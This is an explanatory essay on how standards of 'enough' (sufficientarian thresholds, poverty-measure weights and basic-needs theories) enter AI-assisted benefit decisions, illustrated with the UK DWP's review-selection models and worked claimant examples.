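# Whose conception of a decent life should AI systems use when advising on distribution?

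## How a standard of enough enters AI advice on benefits and policy

Means-tested benefits go to people who have too little, so every such scheme depends on some idea of how much is enough. A standard of enough is that idea expressed as a rule, which sets what officials measure, where they draw the line, and how much weight they give people below it. Officials applied such rules long before they had computers. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now part of the work. Some governments run statistical models that score households or flag claims, and officials can put questions to a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, and get answers in prose.

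People who agree on every fact about a claimant can still disagree about whether that claimant has enough. One person may judge by whether the claimant eats properly and keeps warm, another by what the claimant has a real opportunity to do, and a third by how the claimant feels about life. An AI adviser that recommends one claimant over another relies on one of these standards or a mixture of them, even if nobody chose it. A model that applies an odd standard of hardship could affect every caseload in a department, whereas an official who applies it affects only one. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), for example, pays pensions and benefits to around 23 million people and spent £309.5 billion on welfare payments in 2025-26, according to *DWP's approach to innovation*, a report by the National Audit Office, the country's public spending watchdog.

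### The three parts of a standard

The measure is what the standard counts about a person's life. Income is a common choice because officials can check it, but a scheme can count it before or after rent, for one person or a household, and with or without adjusting for the extra costs of a disability. Other measures don't count money, such as whether someone can heat their home or get to the shops alone, or how they rate their life from 0 to 10.

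A threshold is the level of a measure at which a person counts as having enough, such as an income of £1,200 a month or a life rating of 5. Each threshold applies only to its own measure, so the same person can be above the income threshold and below the life-rating threshold at the same time.

Weight is how much a gain to someone below the line counts, compared with an equal gain to someone else. A scheme might treat everyone below the line alike, or give priority to those furthest below it. It might ignore people above the line, or let a large gain to them outweigh a small gain to people below it. Weight is easy to overlook, but it matters whenever there isn't enough money for every claimant.

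UK legislation specifies who qualifies for each benefit and how to calculate the amount, as the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) explains. The auditor treats a payment at any other rate as irregular because it "does not conform with Parliament's intentions". These rules determine what a claimant is due, but not whether that amount is enough for a decent life. Such rules can also be challenged, as the income threshold for a South African grant was in the courts.

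### Four uses of AI

Governments can use AI to score eligibility, choose claims for review, answer questions from claimants and officials, and compare policies. These uses differ in how much of the standard of enough someone has set before the model is used.

Scoring eligibility means turning data about a household into a grade that decides, or helps decide, whether the household gets support. Peru does this with SISFOH, its household targeting system, which assesses poverty and determines eligibility for social support. Antonio Cordella of the London School of Economics (LSE) and Francesco Gualdi of King's College London made a case study of SISFOH, summarised in LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees*. They examined how the system collects administrative data, turns it into classifications, and uses algorithms to support eligibility decisions. They argue that AI can make delivery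 more efficient and can also change how governments define social problems and decide who deserves support, partly because a complex social reality has to become data before such a system can use it.

A statute can reserve help for poor households, and perhaps set the cut-off, but leave a system's designers to decide which records to use to measure poverty. The designers then partly apply the legislators' definition of poverty and partly create their own, to a degree that depends on how detailed the statute is.

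AI can also do a different job, helping to decide which existing claimants' entitlement staff will check. In 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that identifies claims for review in Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low incomes. The department says staff will make all the decisions, according to International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency* (2026). Researchers have warned that some claimants could be at a disadvantage.

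DWP calls these checks Targeted Case Reviews. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a claim at risk of being incorrect may be paying the claimant too much or too little, or may involve fraud. In October 2026 Lilian Greenwood, answering for the department, told Parliament that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Her answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), also lists Targeted Case Reviews as a check on the accuracy of claims. A model can pick a claim for review without referring it for fraud investigation, so her answer is compatible with the test.

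In this use, the law determines how much income is too much for Universal Credit, not the model or the reviewer. But the model ranks claims for review, and the ranking depends on which errors its developers want it to find. DWP estimates that it overpaid £6.7 billion of Universal Credit in 2025-26, or 8.5 per cent of spending on the benefit, according to the National Audit Office. Across all benefits, claimants missed out on an estimated £3.7 billion through their own errors. The auditor does not class this sum as irregular, because claimants have no legal right to the higher payment until they report the change or provide the evidence. Under the same law, a model built to find overpayments and one built to find missed entitlement would send staff to different people.

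DWP has used a related tool for longer. Since 2021 a model has scored requests for Universal Credit advances, the repayable sums that cover new claimants' living costs until their first regular payment. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, explains that the model flags the requests with the highest risk of fraud, and a member of staff reviews each one and approves or declines it. DWP told the parliamentary committee that examines public spending that staff rejected around 7,000 flagged requests over three years, which directly saved less than £5 million. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024-25 alone, according to its own fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

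The scrutiny also fell unevenly. Trendall reports DWP's finding that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, although staff then rejected the two groups' referred requests at equivalent rates. Claimants aged 35 and over were more likely to be referred, and their referrals were less likely to be correct. DWP has promised to retrain the model. These findings don't cover the newer model for choosing reviews, whose error rates could be better or worse, but they show that a tool can treat groups of claimants differently without changing the eligibility rules.

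Reviews can also cause harm. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) reports the case of a 64-year-old woman in Bristol with a history of suicidal thoughts. Her first review ran from August 2024 to July 2025 and ended with a demand for nearly £2,000. DWP began another within three months, although it is supposed to wait at least six. It apologised and restarted that review, then opened yet another on 12 November 2026. Her doctor had told the department that she believed the reviews were damaging her mental health. DWP has apologised for her distress. Her case is evidence about the effects of reviews, however DWP selects the claims, and provides little evidence about the model under test. But the selection of claims, whether by a person or a model, determines who bears the burden of a review.

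The question a claimant or official asks determines how much of the standard of enough an AI model has to supply. Andrew Western, a junior minister, told Parliament in February 2026 that DWP was adopting AI so that staff "can get more decisions right first time", as Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records. An assistant that answers officials' questions would be one way to pursue that aim. The National Audit Office picks out the more modest uses of keeping child maintenance payments flowing and producing staff training materials.

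If an official asks an AI assistant whether a couple with certain earnings qualifies for Universal Credit, the model should find the rule and do the sum. But suppose a council runs a hardship fund for residents "in greatest need", and the official asks which of two applicants should come first. That phrase contains no measure of need and no threshold, so a model that names one applicant has supplied its own measure and threshold.

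The standard of enough is most open when AI is used to compare policies. In September 2026 Greenwood told Parliament that DWP teams in policy, operations and digital were considering how AI could affect the social security system. The answer was also published under UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). Studying AI's effects on welfare is different from asking a model to choose between reforms, so the example here is invented. It sets the standard of enough at £1,200 a month. One reform pays £50 a month to each of 10,000 people who have £1,150. The other pays £250 a month to each of 2,000 people who have £700. Each reform costs £500,000 a month.

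The first reform brings 10,000 people up to the line and the second brings nobody, since its recipients end at £950. The first is better if the aim is to get as many people as possible to the line, and the second is better if the poorest come first. If the aim is to shrink the total shortfall, the reforms tie, because each closes £500,000 of the gap. These aims share the same measure and threshold and differ only in how they weight people's shortfalls. Existing law is of limited help in choosing the weight, because the government is considering changing that law. A minister can state the weight in advance, but if nobody does, the model's ranking will still imply one.

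### Three claimants and one payment

In a smaller, fictional case, three people claim a single payment of £300 a month. The official income line is £1,200 a month, a figure not taken from any real benefit.

| Claimant | Monthly income | Circumstances | Own rating of life, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1,500 | Spends £400 of it on disability costs; cannot leave home unaided | 6 |
| B | £950 | Cannot afford enough food and heating | 7 |
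| C | £1,800 | Healthy | 3 |

An official asks a model who should be paid.

The official line does not settle who should get the payment, even though only B has an income below £1,200. It would if the scheme's rules gave the payment to whoever has the lowest income, before any deductions, among those below the line. The model has the line and a budget, but the official has mentioned no rule that connects them.

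Even the claim that only B falls below the line depends on what counts as income. A receives £1,500, which is £300 above the line, but has £1,100 after disability costs, which is £100 below it. Only the scheme's rules, or the people with authority to write them, can settle which figure to compare with the line, however much more we learn about A.

If the official does deduct the costs, A falls short by £100 and B by £250. The payment would lift either above the threshold, A to £1,400 or B to £1,250, so the threshold gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The official needs a way to weight the shortfalls, such as putting the larger one first. Splitting the money would not avoid the choice, because the shortfalls add up to £350, which is more than the payment.

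Income may also be the wrong measure. B has the least money and goes short of food and heating, yet gives the highest rating. A cannot go out without help. C is in good health and has the most money, but rates life at 3, half of A's score. Each is the worst off in some respect, and the table does not show which respect matters most.

With more evidence, the official could find out whether C's 3 reflects a bad week or many bad years, whether £300 would buy A enough help to leave the house, and whether it would help C at all. But even after learning what the payment would achieve for each claimant, the official might still not know which achievement should count most.

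A cautious model might apply the official line to income before any deductions, simply because no one has mentioned another rule. That is defensible, but it is also a decision about whose standard to follow, and the official would need to know that the model had made it. If the model just names B, the official cannot tell whether it compared incomes with the line, ranked hunger above confinement at home, or reproduced some pattern in its training data. All three methods lead to B here but could easily lead to different choices for the next applicant, which is one reason researchers have begun to test language models as allocators. A better reply might begin by asking the official whether the £1,200 refers to income before or after disability costs, and who decided that.

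## What a threshold of enough does, and whether it can be justified

Drawing an income line at £1,200 a month suggests that having enough matters in a way that having more does not. Harry Frankfurt, an American philosopher, gave this idea its best-known defence in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987). He argued that economic inequality isn't bad in itself and that what matters morally is that each person has enough money. If everyone did, he wrote, "it would be of no moral consequence whether some had more than others". Modern sufficientarianism, the view that justice is chiefly about everyone having enough, began with that article.

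Frankfurt held that people have enough when they are content, or could reasonably be content, with the money they have, according to the definition quoted in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism* (Timmer, 2021). That probably puts his threshold well above the income at which most governments start paying benefits. He denied in his later book, *On Inequality* (2015), that his arguments had any political implications, as a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out.

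Paula Casal's *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007) splits the view into two claims. The positive thesis is that people's reaching the threshold is especially important. The negative thesis is that equality and priority to the worse off no longer matter once people have reached it. Someone can accept the positive thesis and reject the negative one.

Frankfurt's example supports the positive thesis. Ten people each need five units of food or medicine to survive, and there are 40 units. Equal shares would give everyone four units, and all ten would die. Giving five units each to eight people would save eight lives. The threshold matters here because human bodies get no more benefit from four units than from none.

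Two rival views do without a threshold. A strict egalitarian judges a change by whether it makes people more equal. A prioritarian holds that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is, whatever anyone else has. Suppose the threshold is 100, one person has 200, another has 300, and there is a spare 10 to give away. Both rivals would give it to the person with 200, while someone who accepts the negative thesis sees no reason of justice to prefer either person. But if somebody proposes to destroy 100 of the richer person's money, only the egalitarian has to count that as an improvement in one respect.

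### Counting heads, adding up shortfalls and squaring them

The positive thesis leaves open how to choose between two people who both lack enough. Economists met the same problem when they tried to measure poverty. In the late 1970s Erik Thorbecke, a development economist, was planning a study of food poverty in Kenya and wanted a measure that reflected how far short poor households fell, as well as how many there were. Foster, Greer and Thorbecke (2010) tell the story in *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures*. The formula they devised first appeared in *A Class of Decomposable Poverty Measures* (1984), and the World Bank, UN agencies and individual countries now use it:

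FGT(α) = (1/n) × Σ [(z − yᵢ) / z]^α

Here z is the poverty line, yᵢ is the income of person i, and n is the size of the whole population. The sum covers only people below the line. The expression in square brackets is a person's shortfall as a share of the line, so someone with an income of 40 when the line is 100 has a shortfall of 0.6.

The exponent α controls how much the size of the shortfall matters. At 0, every poor person counts as 1, so the formula gives the share of the population below the line. At 1, each person counts in proportion to the shortfall. At 2, the formula squares the shortfall, so someone twice as far below the line counts four times as much. Foster and colleagues call α a measure of "poverty aversion". As α grows without limit, only the condition of the poorest matters.

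In a population of two, P has 95 and Q has 40, and the threshold is 100. An official has one indivisible benefit of 10 to give, which would raise P to 105 or Q to 50.

| Exponent | What the formula measures | Before | If P gets it | If Q gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Share of people below the line | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 1 | Average shortfall | 0.325 | 0.300 | 0.275 |
| 2 | Average squared shortfall | 0.181 | 0.180 | 0.126 |

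Lower numbers mean less poverty. Counting the people below the line favours P, who would cross it, while Q would stay below it. Adding up the shortfalls favours Q, because the total falls by 10 if Q gets the money and by only 5 if P does. The other half of P's benefit is income above the line, which the formula doesn't count. If the shortfalls are squared before they are added, the total falls 44 times as much when Q gets the money as when P does.

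Adding up shortfalls gives no special weight to the poorest. That rule ranks Q above P only because half of P's benefit is surplus. The two reforms compared earlier had no surplus, so they tied.

The exponent also implies how many people's gains it takes to match one person's. Suppose the official could give 10 either to Q or to each of several people like P. If the official only counts how many people are below the threshold, helping one P outweighs helping Q. At exponent 1, helping two people like P exactly balances helping Q, and at exponent 2 it takes 44. Income surveys can't show which of these numbers is right. But an official who has never thought about exponents could still say whether helping three people like P would be better than helping Q, and the answer would rule out some exponents.

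Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, had already proposed a different rule, which weights each shortfall by the person's rank among the poor. The least poor person gets a weight of 1, the next 2, and so on down to the poorest. If only P and Q were below the line, Q's shortfall would get twice the weight of P's. If another 1,000 people had incomes between theirs, Q's shortfall would get 1,002 times the weight of P's, although nothing about P or Q had changed. Foster and colleagues objected to this and weighted each shortfall by its own size instead.

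An adviser choosing between two people therefore needs a weighting rule as well as a line, just as one comparing reforms does.

### Helping people who are nearly there

If we maximize the number of people who have enough, we help someone who is 5 short and pass over Q, who is worse off. Liam Shields discusses this objection in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (2012). It applies to ordinary cases too, because any office with a target for moving people over a line has a reason to start with those closest to it.

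Economists have identified two related faults in head counts. Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani (2022), in *Sufficientarianism*, show that counting heads can favour a more unequal distribution of the same total. In a rescaled version of their example, the line is 100, one person has 125 and another has nothing. Moving 50 from the richer person to the poorer one leaves them with 75 and 50. Their incomes are much closer, but nobody is above the line, so the head count gets worse. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, add that a head count can fail to register a gain that leaves nobody worse off. If Q were the only claimant, giving Q the 10 would score no higher on a head count than leaving it in the bank.

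One defence is that counting how many people reach the line is right when reaching it makes a sharp difference to them, as it does for the ten people who need five units each. This is seldom true of income lines, but it can be. If P needs exactly 100 to pay the rent and will lose the flat at 95, the last 5 could matter more to P than 10 would to Q. The official would have to find out whether this is so, because P's being below the line doesn't establish it.

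Another defence keeps the threshold but stops counting how many people reach it. Roger Crisp's version, in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003), gives absolute priority to people below the line and, among them, more weight to those who are worse off. Bossert and colleagues partly formalise it as a two-step procedure that compares the weighted totals for people below the line first, and considers everyone else only to break a tie. Under this procedure, Q gets the benefit, and a gain that leaves nobody worse off always counts as an improvement.

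Absolute priority for people below the threshold means that the smallest gain to one of them outweighs any gain, however large, to any number of people above it. Segall, in *What is the Point of Sufficiency?*, notes that people usually find this attractive because no quantity of small pleasures for the comfortable can outweigh one person's suffering. But some people will always be below the threshold because of rare diseases or accidents that are hard to prevent. A government that took the rule literally would spend more and more on ever smaller improvements for them, and could never justify funding a library or a park.

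Shields offers a more moderate position, the shift thesis, on which our reasons for benefiting people change once they have enough but don't disappear, so people below the threshold can get extra weight without getting all of it. Segall argues that such a view is no longer distinctively sufficientarian, because egalitarians and prioritarians would also rather help the person below. Timmer disagrees, because prioritarians reduce the weight gradually as people become better off and treat no level as special, whereas sufficientarians treat the threshold itself as a reason to change the weight. The dispute is partly over what counts as sufficientarianism, and an official choosing between P and Q doesn't need to settle it. The objection is a good one against counting how many people are below a threshold, but it is weak against combining thresholds with a rule that gives more weight to larger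 shortfalls.

### Inequality among people who have enough

Casal argues against the negative thesis with the example of a hospital that already gives every patient enough medicine, food and comfort. The hospital then receives a donation that includes rooms for visitors, delicious meals and the best of world cinema, and the administrators arbitrarily give all of it to a few patients. Casal says this is unfair even though every patient has enough, and it is hard to disagree.

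Crisp has an example, also persuasive, that points the other way. He imagines a choice between giving fine wine to some rich people and giving it to some even richer ones, and finds it absurd that the merely rich should have a claim to priority. The cases may differ because hospital administrators have a duty to treat their patients impartially, while nobody has a duty to supply wine. A defender of Frankfurt could say that the administrators broke a rule about fair treatment, not one about distribution. But then treating people justly would require more than making sure they have enough. Public money is also more like the hospital's donation than the wine.

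Frankfurt thought that the harms people blame on inequality really come from some people having too little. *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism* calls this the basic structure of the argument, which later writers repeat with welfare or capability in place of money. The argument explains much of what is wrong with a society that has both mansions and hungry children. It works less well for goods whose value depends on what other people have. If every school is good enough but some parents buy a far better education, their children may still take most of the best jobs. For this reason, philosophers who discuss education have suggested different rules above and below the threshold.

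Other defenders weaken the negative thesis. In 2015 Frankfurt himself wrote that inequality above the line would be "of no special or deliberate concern", which is milder than "no moral consequence". *Why not More Equality?* distinguishes indifference to such inequality from agnosticism about it, and places Shields among the agnostics. An agnostic can still focus on people who have too little, for practical reasons. Farrelly (2007) reports in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* that Casal concludes that principles of sufficiency can supplement principles of equality and priority but can't replace them.

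How much this matters depends on the adviser's task. When a council divides a hardship fund among people who are all below the line, it can ignore inequality above the line without much harm, because no one above it is applying. Inequality above the line matters more when comparing tax and benefit reforms. Suppose two reforms both lift everyone to 100, but one takes the money from people with 110 and the other from people with 1,000. As long as the taxpayers keep at least 100, both reforms get a perfect score on the poverty formula at every exponent. For this reason, Bossert and colleagues warn that poverty measures are unsuitable for judging whole distributions. A model that ranks reforms by poverty alone is applying the negative thesis, and at a much lower line than Frankfurt had in mind.

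### Whether every line is arbitrary

Why should the threshold be 100, and not 99 or 101? Richard Arneson, a critic of sufficientarianism, argues that a small change in the facts shouldn't cause a large change in what we ought to do. Having money, being healthy and running one's own life all come in degrees. Casal finds it strange that someone could drop from absolute priority to no priority on reaching the threshold.

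Segall goes further and argues that no basic value could justify a threshold. Ending poverty and strengthening democracy are worthy aims, but he thinks their value comes from something more basic, such as welfare or equality, and that no such basic value includes a threshold. He limits his argument to claims about which outcomes are better, and says it doesn't directly challenge the view that sufficiency is a duty of justice. Most questions about benefits are about what the state owes people, so the argument doesn't directly apply to most of them.

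Crisp places the line where a person's request for help would no longer arouse compassion in an impartial spectator. Segall objects that if a poor man strikes gold, things get better although nobody has shown him compassion. That is a fair objection to using compassion to explain why having enough is good. As a method for finding the line, Crisp's test has a more practical weakness, because sympathetic and fair-minded people stop feeling compassion at different points.

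Timmer collects several replies to the charge of arbitrariness. One is that day and night differ even though there is no exact moment when one becomes the other, and the same can be true of having and lacking enough. Another is that some aims can be met completely. Once people are free from deprivation, it makes little sense to call them extremely free from it, so a threshold at that point isn't arbitrary. Martha Nussbaum, for example, sets a separate threshold for each of ten capabilities.

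Timmer's main reply is political. A society can have good reasons to adopt some line even if it has no decisive reason to prefer 100 to 99. If it chooses the number through fair democratic procedures, and people can challenge the result, the number is legitimate for the time being. People seem willing to make such choices, and groups in experiments have often agreed on an income floor. For unclear cases, Timmer suggests treating people as below the line by default unless someone can show that they are above it. An AI adviser could easily apply that default, provided officials have adopted it.

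The choice of weighting rule affects how much harm an arbitrary line can do. If the line in the case of P and Q moves from 100 to 106, P can reach only 105, so a head count no longer favours anyone. Total shortfall, which favoured Q, now produces a tie because either person could use the full 10. Squared shortfall still favours Q, by about ten to one. Under the squared rule, a person's weight shrinks towards zero as their income approaches the line, so their priority doesn't drop suddenly when they cross it. This doesn't help with eligibility, where someone at 99 may get a payment and someone at 101 may get nothing. But it does mean that an official who is unsure where the line should be can often still be sure who should come first.

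### Hassoun's test of a minimally good life

Nicole Hassoun, a philosopher at Binghamton University, has tried to give the line some content. Hassoun (2021), in *Sufficiency and the Minimally Good Life*, complains that existing accounts don't give policymakers nearly enough guidance, and sketches a mechanism for finding the threshold. She develops it in a companion article, *Good Enough?*, and in a book, *A Minimally Good Life* (2024). In outline, it works like this:

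1. Choose a particular person and imagine living that person's life as that person, with the same body, mind, history and surroundings.
2. Judge the life as someone who is reasonable, caring and free. A caring judge minds how the life goes, and a free one is under no pressure to settle for little.
3. Ask whether such a judge would be content to live that life.
4. If not, work out what is missing. The person needs it for a minimally good life.
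5. Ask whether other people could provide it without giving up their own ability to live well enough. If they could, they should help.

Claimant A from the earlier example falls below the income line only after disability costs are deducted, and cannot leave home unaided. An official who ignores those costs would look no further into A's case. Hassoun's first step requires the official to think about the costs and the confinement, and a caring judge would probably say that A lacks the help needed to get out. The second step keeps the official from relying on B's cheerful rating of 7 out of 10. B goes without enough food and heating, and a judge who was free to hope for more would be unlikely to accept that.

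However, the procedure doesn't produce an amount of money. It might show that A needs help to leave the house, but someone still has to decide how often and find out what that costs. It also deals with one life at a time, while a benefit scheme needs a rule that staff can apply to millions of people they will never meet. Careful judges may also disagree, since one might be content with one outing a week and another might find that intolerable. Calling both reasonable doesn't settle which is right.

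Officials could get more use from the procedure by testing a line they already have. If they can describe someone with exactly £1,200 a month whose life no reasonable, caring and free person would accept, the line is too low for people in that position, or income is the wrong thing to measure. They could repeat the test for a few typical households, such as a single pensioner or a couple with a disabled child, and adjust the rule where it fails.

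A language model could act as the judge and give an answer for every household on record in seconds. The model's judgment of what is reasonable would then set the threshold, and the officials would need another reason to trust it.

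## Basic needs as the standard

A theory of basic needs starts from what every life requires, so officials can turn it into a general rule more easily than Hassoun's procedure, which examines one life at a time. A basic need is something without which any person suffers serious harm, whatever that person wants. The philosopher Len Doyal and the social policy scholar Ian Gough developed an influential theory of such needs in *A Theory of Human Need* (1991).

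### Health and autonomy

Doyal and Gough define serious harm as whatever badly damages a person's ability to pursue a good life as that person sees it. Feeling anxious or unhappy isn't the same as being seriously harmed. They ask what people must have to pursue any goal, whether they want to raise children, make money or enter a monastery. As Gough explains in *Lists and thresholds*, people must be alive and well enough to act. They must also be able to choose an aim, form beliefs about how to achieve it, and learn from the results. Everyone therefore needs physical health and autonomy.

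In this theory, autonomy depends on three things. People need the mental and emotional capacity to act, which severe depression can take away. They need to understand their own culture and what others expect of them. They also need opportunities to take part in the activities that matter in every society, such as working and bringing up children. Gough (2014) argues in *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare* that people develop their abilities by dealing with others, so autonomy presupposes interdependence.

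Health and autonomy are too abstract to use directly in assessing claims, so Doyal and Gough add eleven intermediate needs. Six mainly serve health: nutritious food and clean water, protective housing, a safe workplace, a safe physical environment, safe birth control and childbearing, and appropriate health care. The other five mainly serve autonomy: a secure childhood, close relationships, physical security, economic security and education. Something belongs on the list only if it contributes to health or autonomy in every culture. Doyal and Gough exclude sex, for example, because some people live healthy, autonomous lives without it.

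Satisfiers are the goods, services, activities and relationships that meet a need in a given place. Everyone needs nutrition and shelter, but rice or potatoes can supply the calories, and a home in Glasgow requires heating that a home in Singapore doesn't. An official who confused needs with satisfiers could treat local habits as requirements for everybody.

### How a need differs from a want

A diabetic needs insulin even if he has never heard of it, because the need depends on his body and on what insulin does. To use Gough's example, whether he prefers David Bowie to the Beatles depends on his beliefs and attitudes. So people can be wrong about what they need, and can want things that don't meet any need.

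Economists usually assume that enough of one good can make up for losing a little of another. Gough argues in *Sufficiency as a Value Standard* that this isn't true of needs, since more education doesn't immediately help someone who is ill from lack of vitamin C. There are a few exceptions. For example, people in cold places need more food, so warmth can replace some of it.

If Gough is right, some common measures of poverty are faulty. *Global Poverty Beyond the Official Line* (2026) explains that the Multidimensional Poverty Index, an international measure covering health, education and living standards, counts people as poor if they are deprived in at least a third of its weighted indicators. Someone with a single severe deprivation may therefore not count as poor. A standard consistent with Gough's point would need a separate threshold for each need.

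### Gough's argument against preferences

Gough's main target is the view, common in welfare economics, that people are well off to the extent that they get what they prefer. His argument against using preferences as the public standard has six main premises:

1. People sometimes want things out of ignorance or bad reasoning, so getting what they want can leave them worse off.
2. Wants adapt to circumstances. Deprived people may learn to want little, while people in rich societies keep wanting more.
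3. Markets and other institutions shape what people want, so wants can't provide an independent test of how well those institutions serve people.
4. Wants have no necessary limit, whereas needs do. Beyond some point, extra calories do nothing for health.
5. If all wants have the same status, a gourmet's wish for more seasoning is the same kind of claim as a starving child's wish for water.
6. Nobody can observe the preferences of future generations, but we can be confident that they will need clean water.

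Gough concludes that needs should come before wants when the two conflict or resources are scarce. He doesn't reject preferences altogether.

An economist could answer the first premise by counting only informed preferences, because a diabetic who understood his illness would want insulin. That reply works less well against the second premise, since someone can know all the facts and still have given up hoping for more. The fourth premise, which makes it possible to draw a line, is weaker than it looks. Gough concedes that huge sums can buy marginal improvements in health, and that education and economic security raise a milder form of the same problem.

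The fifth premise matters most for benefits. Doyal and Gough support it by arguing that societies impose duties on their members, that nobody can perform duties without some health and autonomy, and that it is inconsistent to demand the duties while withholding the means. But this argument supports claims only for people who have duties, and someone too disabled to have any surely has as strong a claim to food as anyone else.

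### From a need to an amount of money

To turn a list of needs into an income line, someone has to choose satisfiers, decide how much of each is enough, and find out what it all costs. Rao and Min (2017), in *Decent Living Standards*, go most of the way. They propose a list of material things that people everywhere ought to have, drawing on Doyal and Gough among others. Some of its items are:

| Item | Amount | Basis for the amount or the item |
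|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator | A modest one, such as 100 litres | Ownership is above 90%, or heading there, among better-off urban households in four emerging economies |
| Floor space | 30 m² for up to three people, plus 10 m² for each extra person | Guidelines in Taiwan and Korea, and typical homes in China and India |
| Water | 50 litres per person a day | An estimate of what people need for washing |
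| Schooling | Nine years | The low end of the nine to twelve years that most countries require |
| Health care | $450–700 per person a year, adjusted for local prices | Spending in the more efficient half of countries with fairly long life expectancy and low infant mortality |

The first value judgement is about which harms count. Rao and Min count extreme discomfort as well as illness, so their list includes shared washing machines, which spare people (usually women) hours of heavy work. They acknowledge that deciding when lost time becomes harmful takes judgement.

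Choosing satisfiers involves another judgement. An item qualifies if it helps to meet a need, doesn't stop anyone else from meeting theirs, and is either the only way to meet some need or overwhelmingly popular wherever people can get and afford it. Rao and Min concede that refrigerators are hard to call essential in cities where people can buy fresh food every day, but include them largely because almost everyone wants one. Preferences therefore count, though only in choosing among ways of meeting a need. Other researchers have chosen differently. *Energy requirements for securing wellbeing in Switzerland*, for example, adds cleaning products and public indoor space to earlier versions of the list.

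Science can partly settle the quantities, but Rao and Min know of no moral basis for a minimum length of life. They look instead for the range in which more health spending goes with longer lives, and find it at a life expectancy of roughly 70 to 75 years. A government can use this range to judge where extra money stops achieving much, but not how long a life people are entitled to. Small details can also affect who meets the standard. Rao and Min's summary table lists one phone per adult, but their text lists one per household, so a couple sharing a phone would meet only the household standard.

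Doyal and Gough set their own thresholds by the best results that any country has achieved. In the late 1980s they chose Sweden, with Costa Rica and Sri Lanka as more realistic models for middle-income and poor countries. Gough admits that this hardly amounts to the independent threshold they set out to find. He also accepts much of the development scholar Des Gasper's criticism that the theory starts with avoiding serious harm as its standard and ends with the best achievable health and autonomy. Those standards are very different, and an official would have to say which one a scheme uses.

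Rao and Min don't put a price on their list, so statisticians have to do that for each country. *Cost of Living Indicators 2023* (Department of Statistics Malaysia, 2024), for example, uses household spending and price data to estimate the basic expenditure of decent living. Statisticians have to judge whether to use the lowest price in the region or the price at the nearest shop. Public services also affect the estimate, because a household needs no extra income for health care that is free.

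An income line can also change without any change in prices. The World Bank's line for extreme poverty is now $3.00 a day, adjusted for price differences between countries. India's Press Information Bureau quotes the Bank's explanation that most of the latest increase came from poor countries revising their national poverty lines.

### A threshold that some people can never reach

Need theorists answer the charge that every threshold is arbitrary by arguing that a small step can matter a great deal if it takes someone from lacking autonomy to having it. Davies (2023), in *What Do 'Humans' Need?*, argues that this reply leads to a dilemma. If the threshold includes only what every human being needs, such as oxygen and enough calories, it is far too low. If it includes autonomy, it isn't universal, because some people with severe cognitive disabilities can't form long-term goals whatever help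 they get. Davies stresses that this is true of only some people with cognitive disabilities, and that autonomy is deeply important to many others.

People who can't be autonomous can still have good lives, with happiness and loving relationships. A standard on which they can never have enough implies that their lives can't be good, and hospital staff who believed this might give them less priority when treatment is scarce. The threshold is supposed to matter because crossing it makes such a difference. That gives us no reason to bring people as close to it as possible if they will never cross it, and more independence may not improve their lives at all.

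Doyal and Gough's list includes close relationships and physical security, which people who will never be autonomous need as much as anyone. In their theory, however, both matter mainly as means to autonomy. Counting them for these people would require another reason, and the obvious one is that they make these people's lives better.

Davies proposes that we also ask whether people find their lives tolerable. A life can be intolerable in his sense even if the person carries on, because its burdens may cause great distress or stop them from doing things they used to value. Officials can judge this from people's behaviour as well as from what they say. For example, someone who gives up a favourite activity because of pain has shown that the pain is serious. For people who can't weigh such choices, officials would look for distress or emotional shutdown.

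On this view, helping people becomes especially urgent when they find their situation intolerable. But a tolerable life isn't necessarily good enough, because someone who is capable of autonomy but lacks it still falls short, even if they can tolerate their situation. Davies admits he has no good answer for how a state should choose between making one person's life tolerable and protecting another's autonomy.

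One worry is that some people have expensive tastes, such as a rich man who might find life intolerable without four foreign holidays a year. Davies replies that the same money could often make life tolerable for several other people, and that claims are weaker when people could more easily change their preferences. He would also demand more evidence from someone who seems to have everything. These replies are sensible, but the last relies on a shared idea of what people ordinarily need, so tolerability can't replace a list of needs.

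People also adapt to bad conditions. Davies points out that, on his view, tolerating a situation is never a reason to deny someone help on other grounds. He also says that people who become disabled often develop new aims through reflection, and that there is nothing wrong with preferences formed that way. Still, if two people are equally hungry and only one finds it intolerable, his view gives that person the stronger claim. The other may lose out because they have learned to put up with hunger. Davies accepts that his view reduces this problem but does not remove it.

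### Who decides what people need

Critics call need theories paternalistic because experts draw up the list and may overrule what people say they want. Gough replies that experts should settle only part of the question. Scientists can say which nutrients prevent disease, but the people concerned know which foods they can cook and which services they can reach. Doyal and Gough therefore want experts and the public to work out together what meets each need, and to compromise where they disagree. The UK's Minimum Income Standard, a budget based on lists that groups of the public agree on, gives ordinary people the leading role.

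That reply doesn't fully answer the charge, because Doyal and Gough don't allow compromise about the general character of basic needs. Someone who values religious obedience far above autonomy can influence how the state meets the need for autonomy, but not whether autonomy counts as a basic need. Gough also concedes that how to reconcile expert and everyday knowledge "remains to be tackled". The charge is weaker for cash benefits, because an official can use a list of needs to decide who gets £300 and still let the recipient spend it on anything.

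### What the three claimants need

An income line of £1,200, with no deduction for disability costs, favours B, who has £950. A list of needs also supports B's claim, because going without enough food and heating threatens health.

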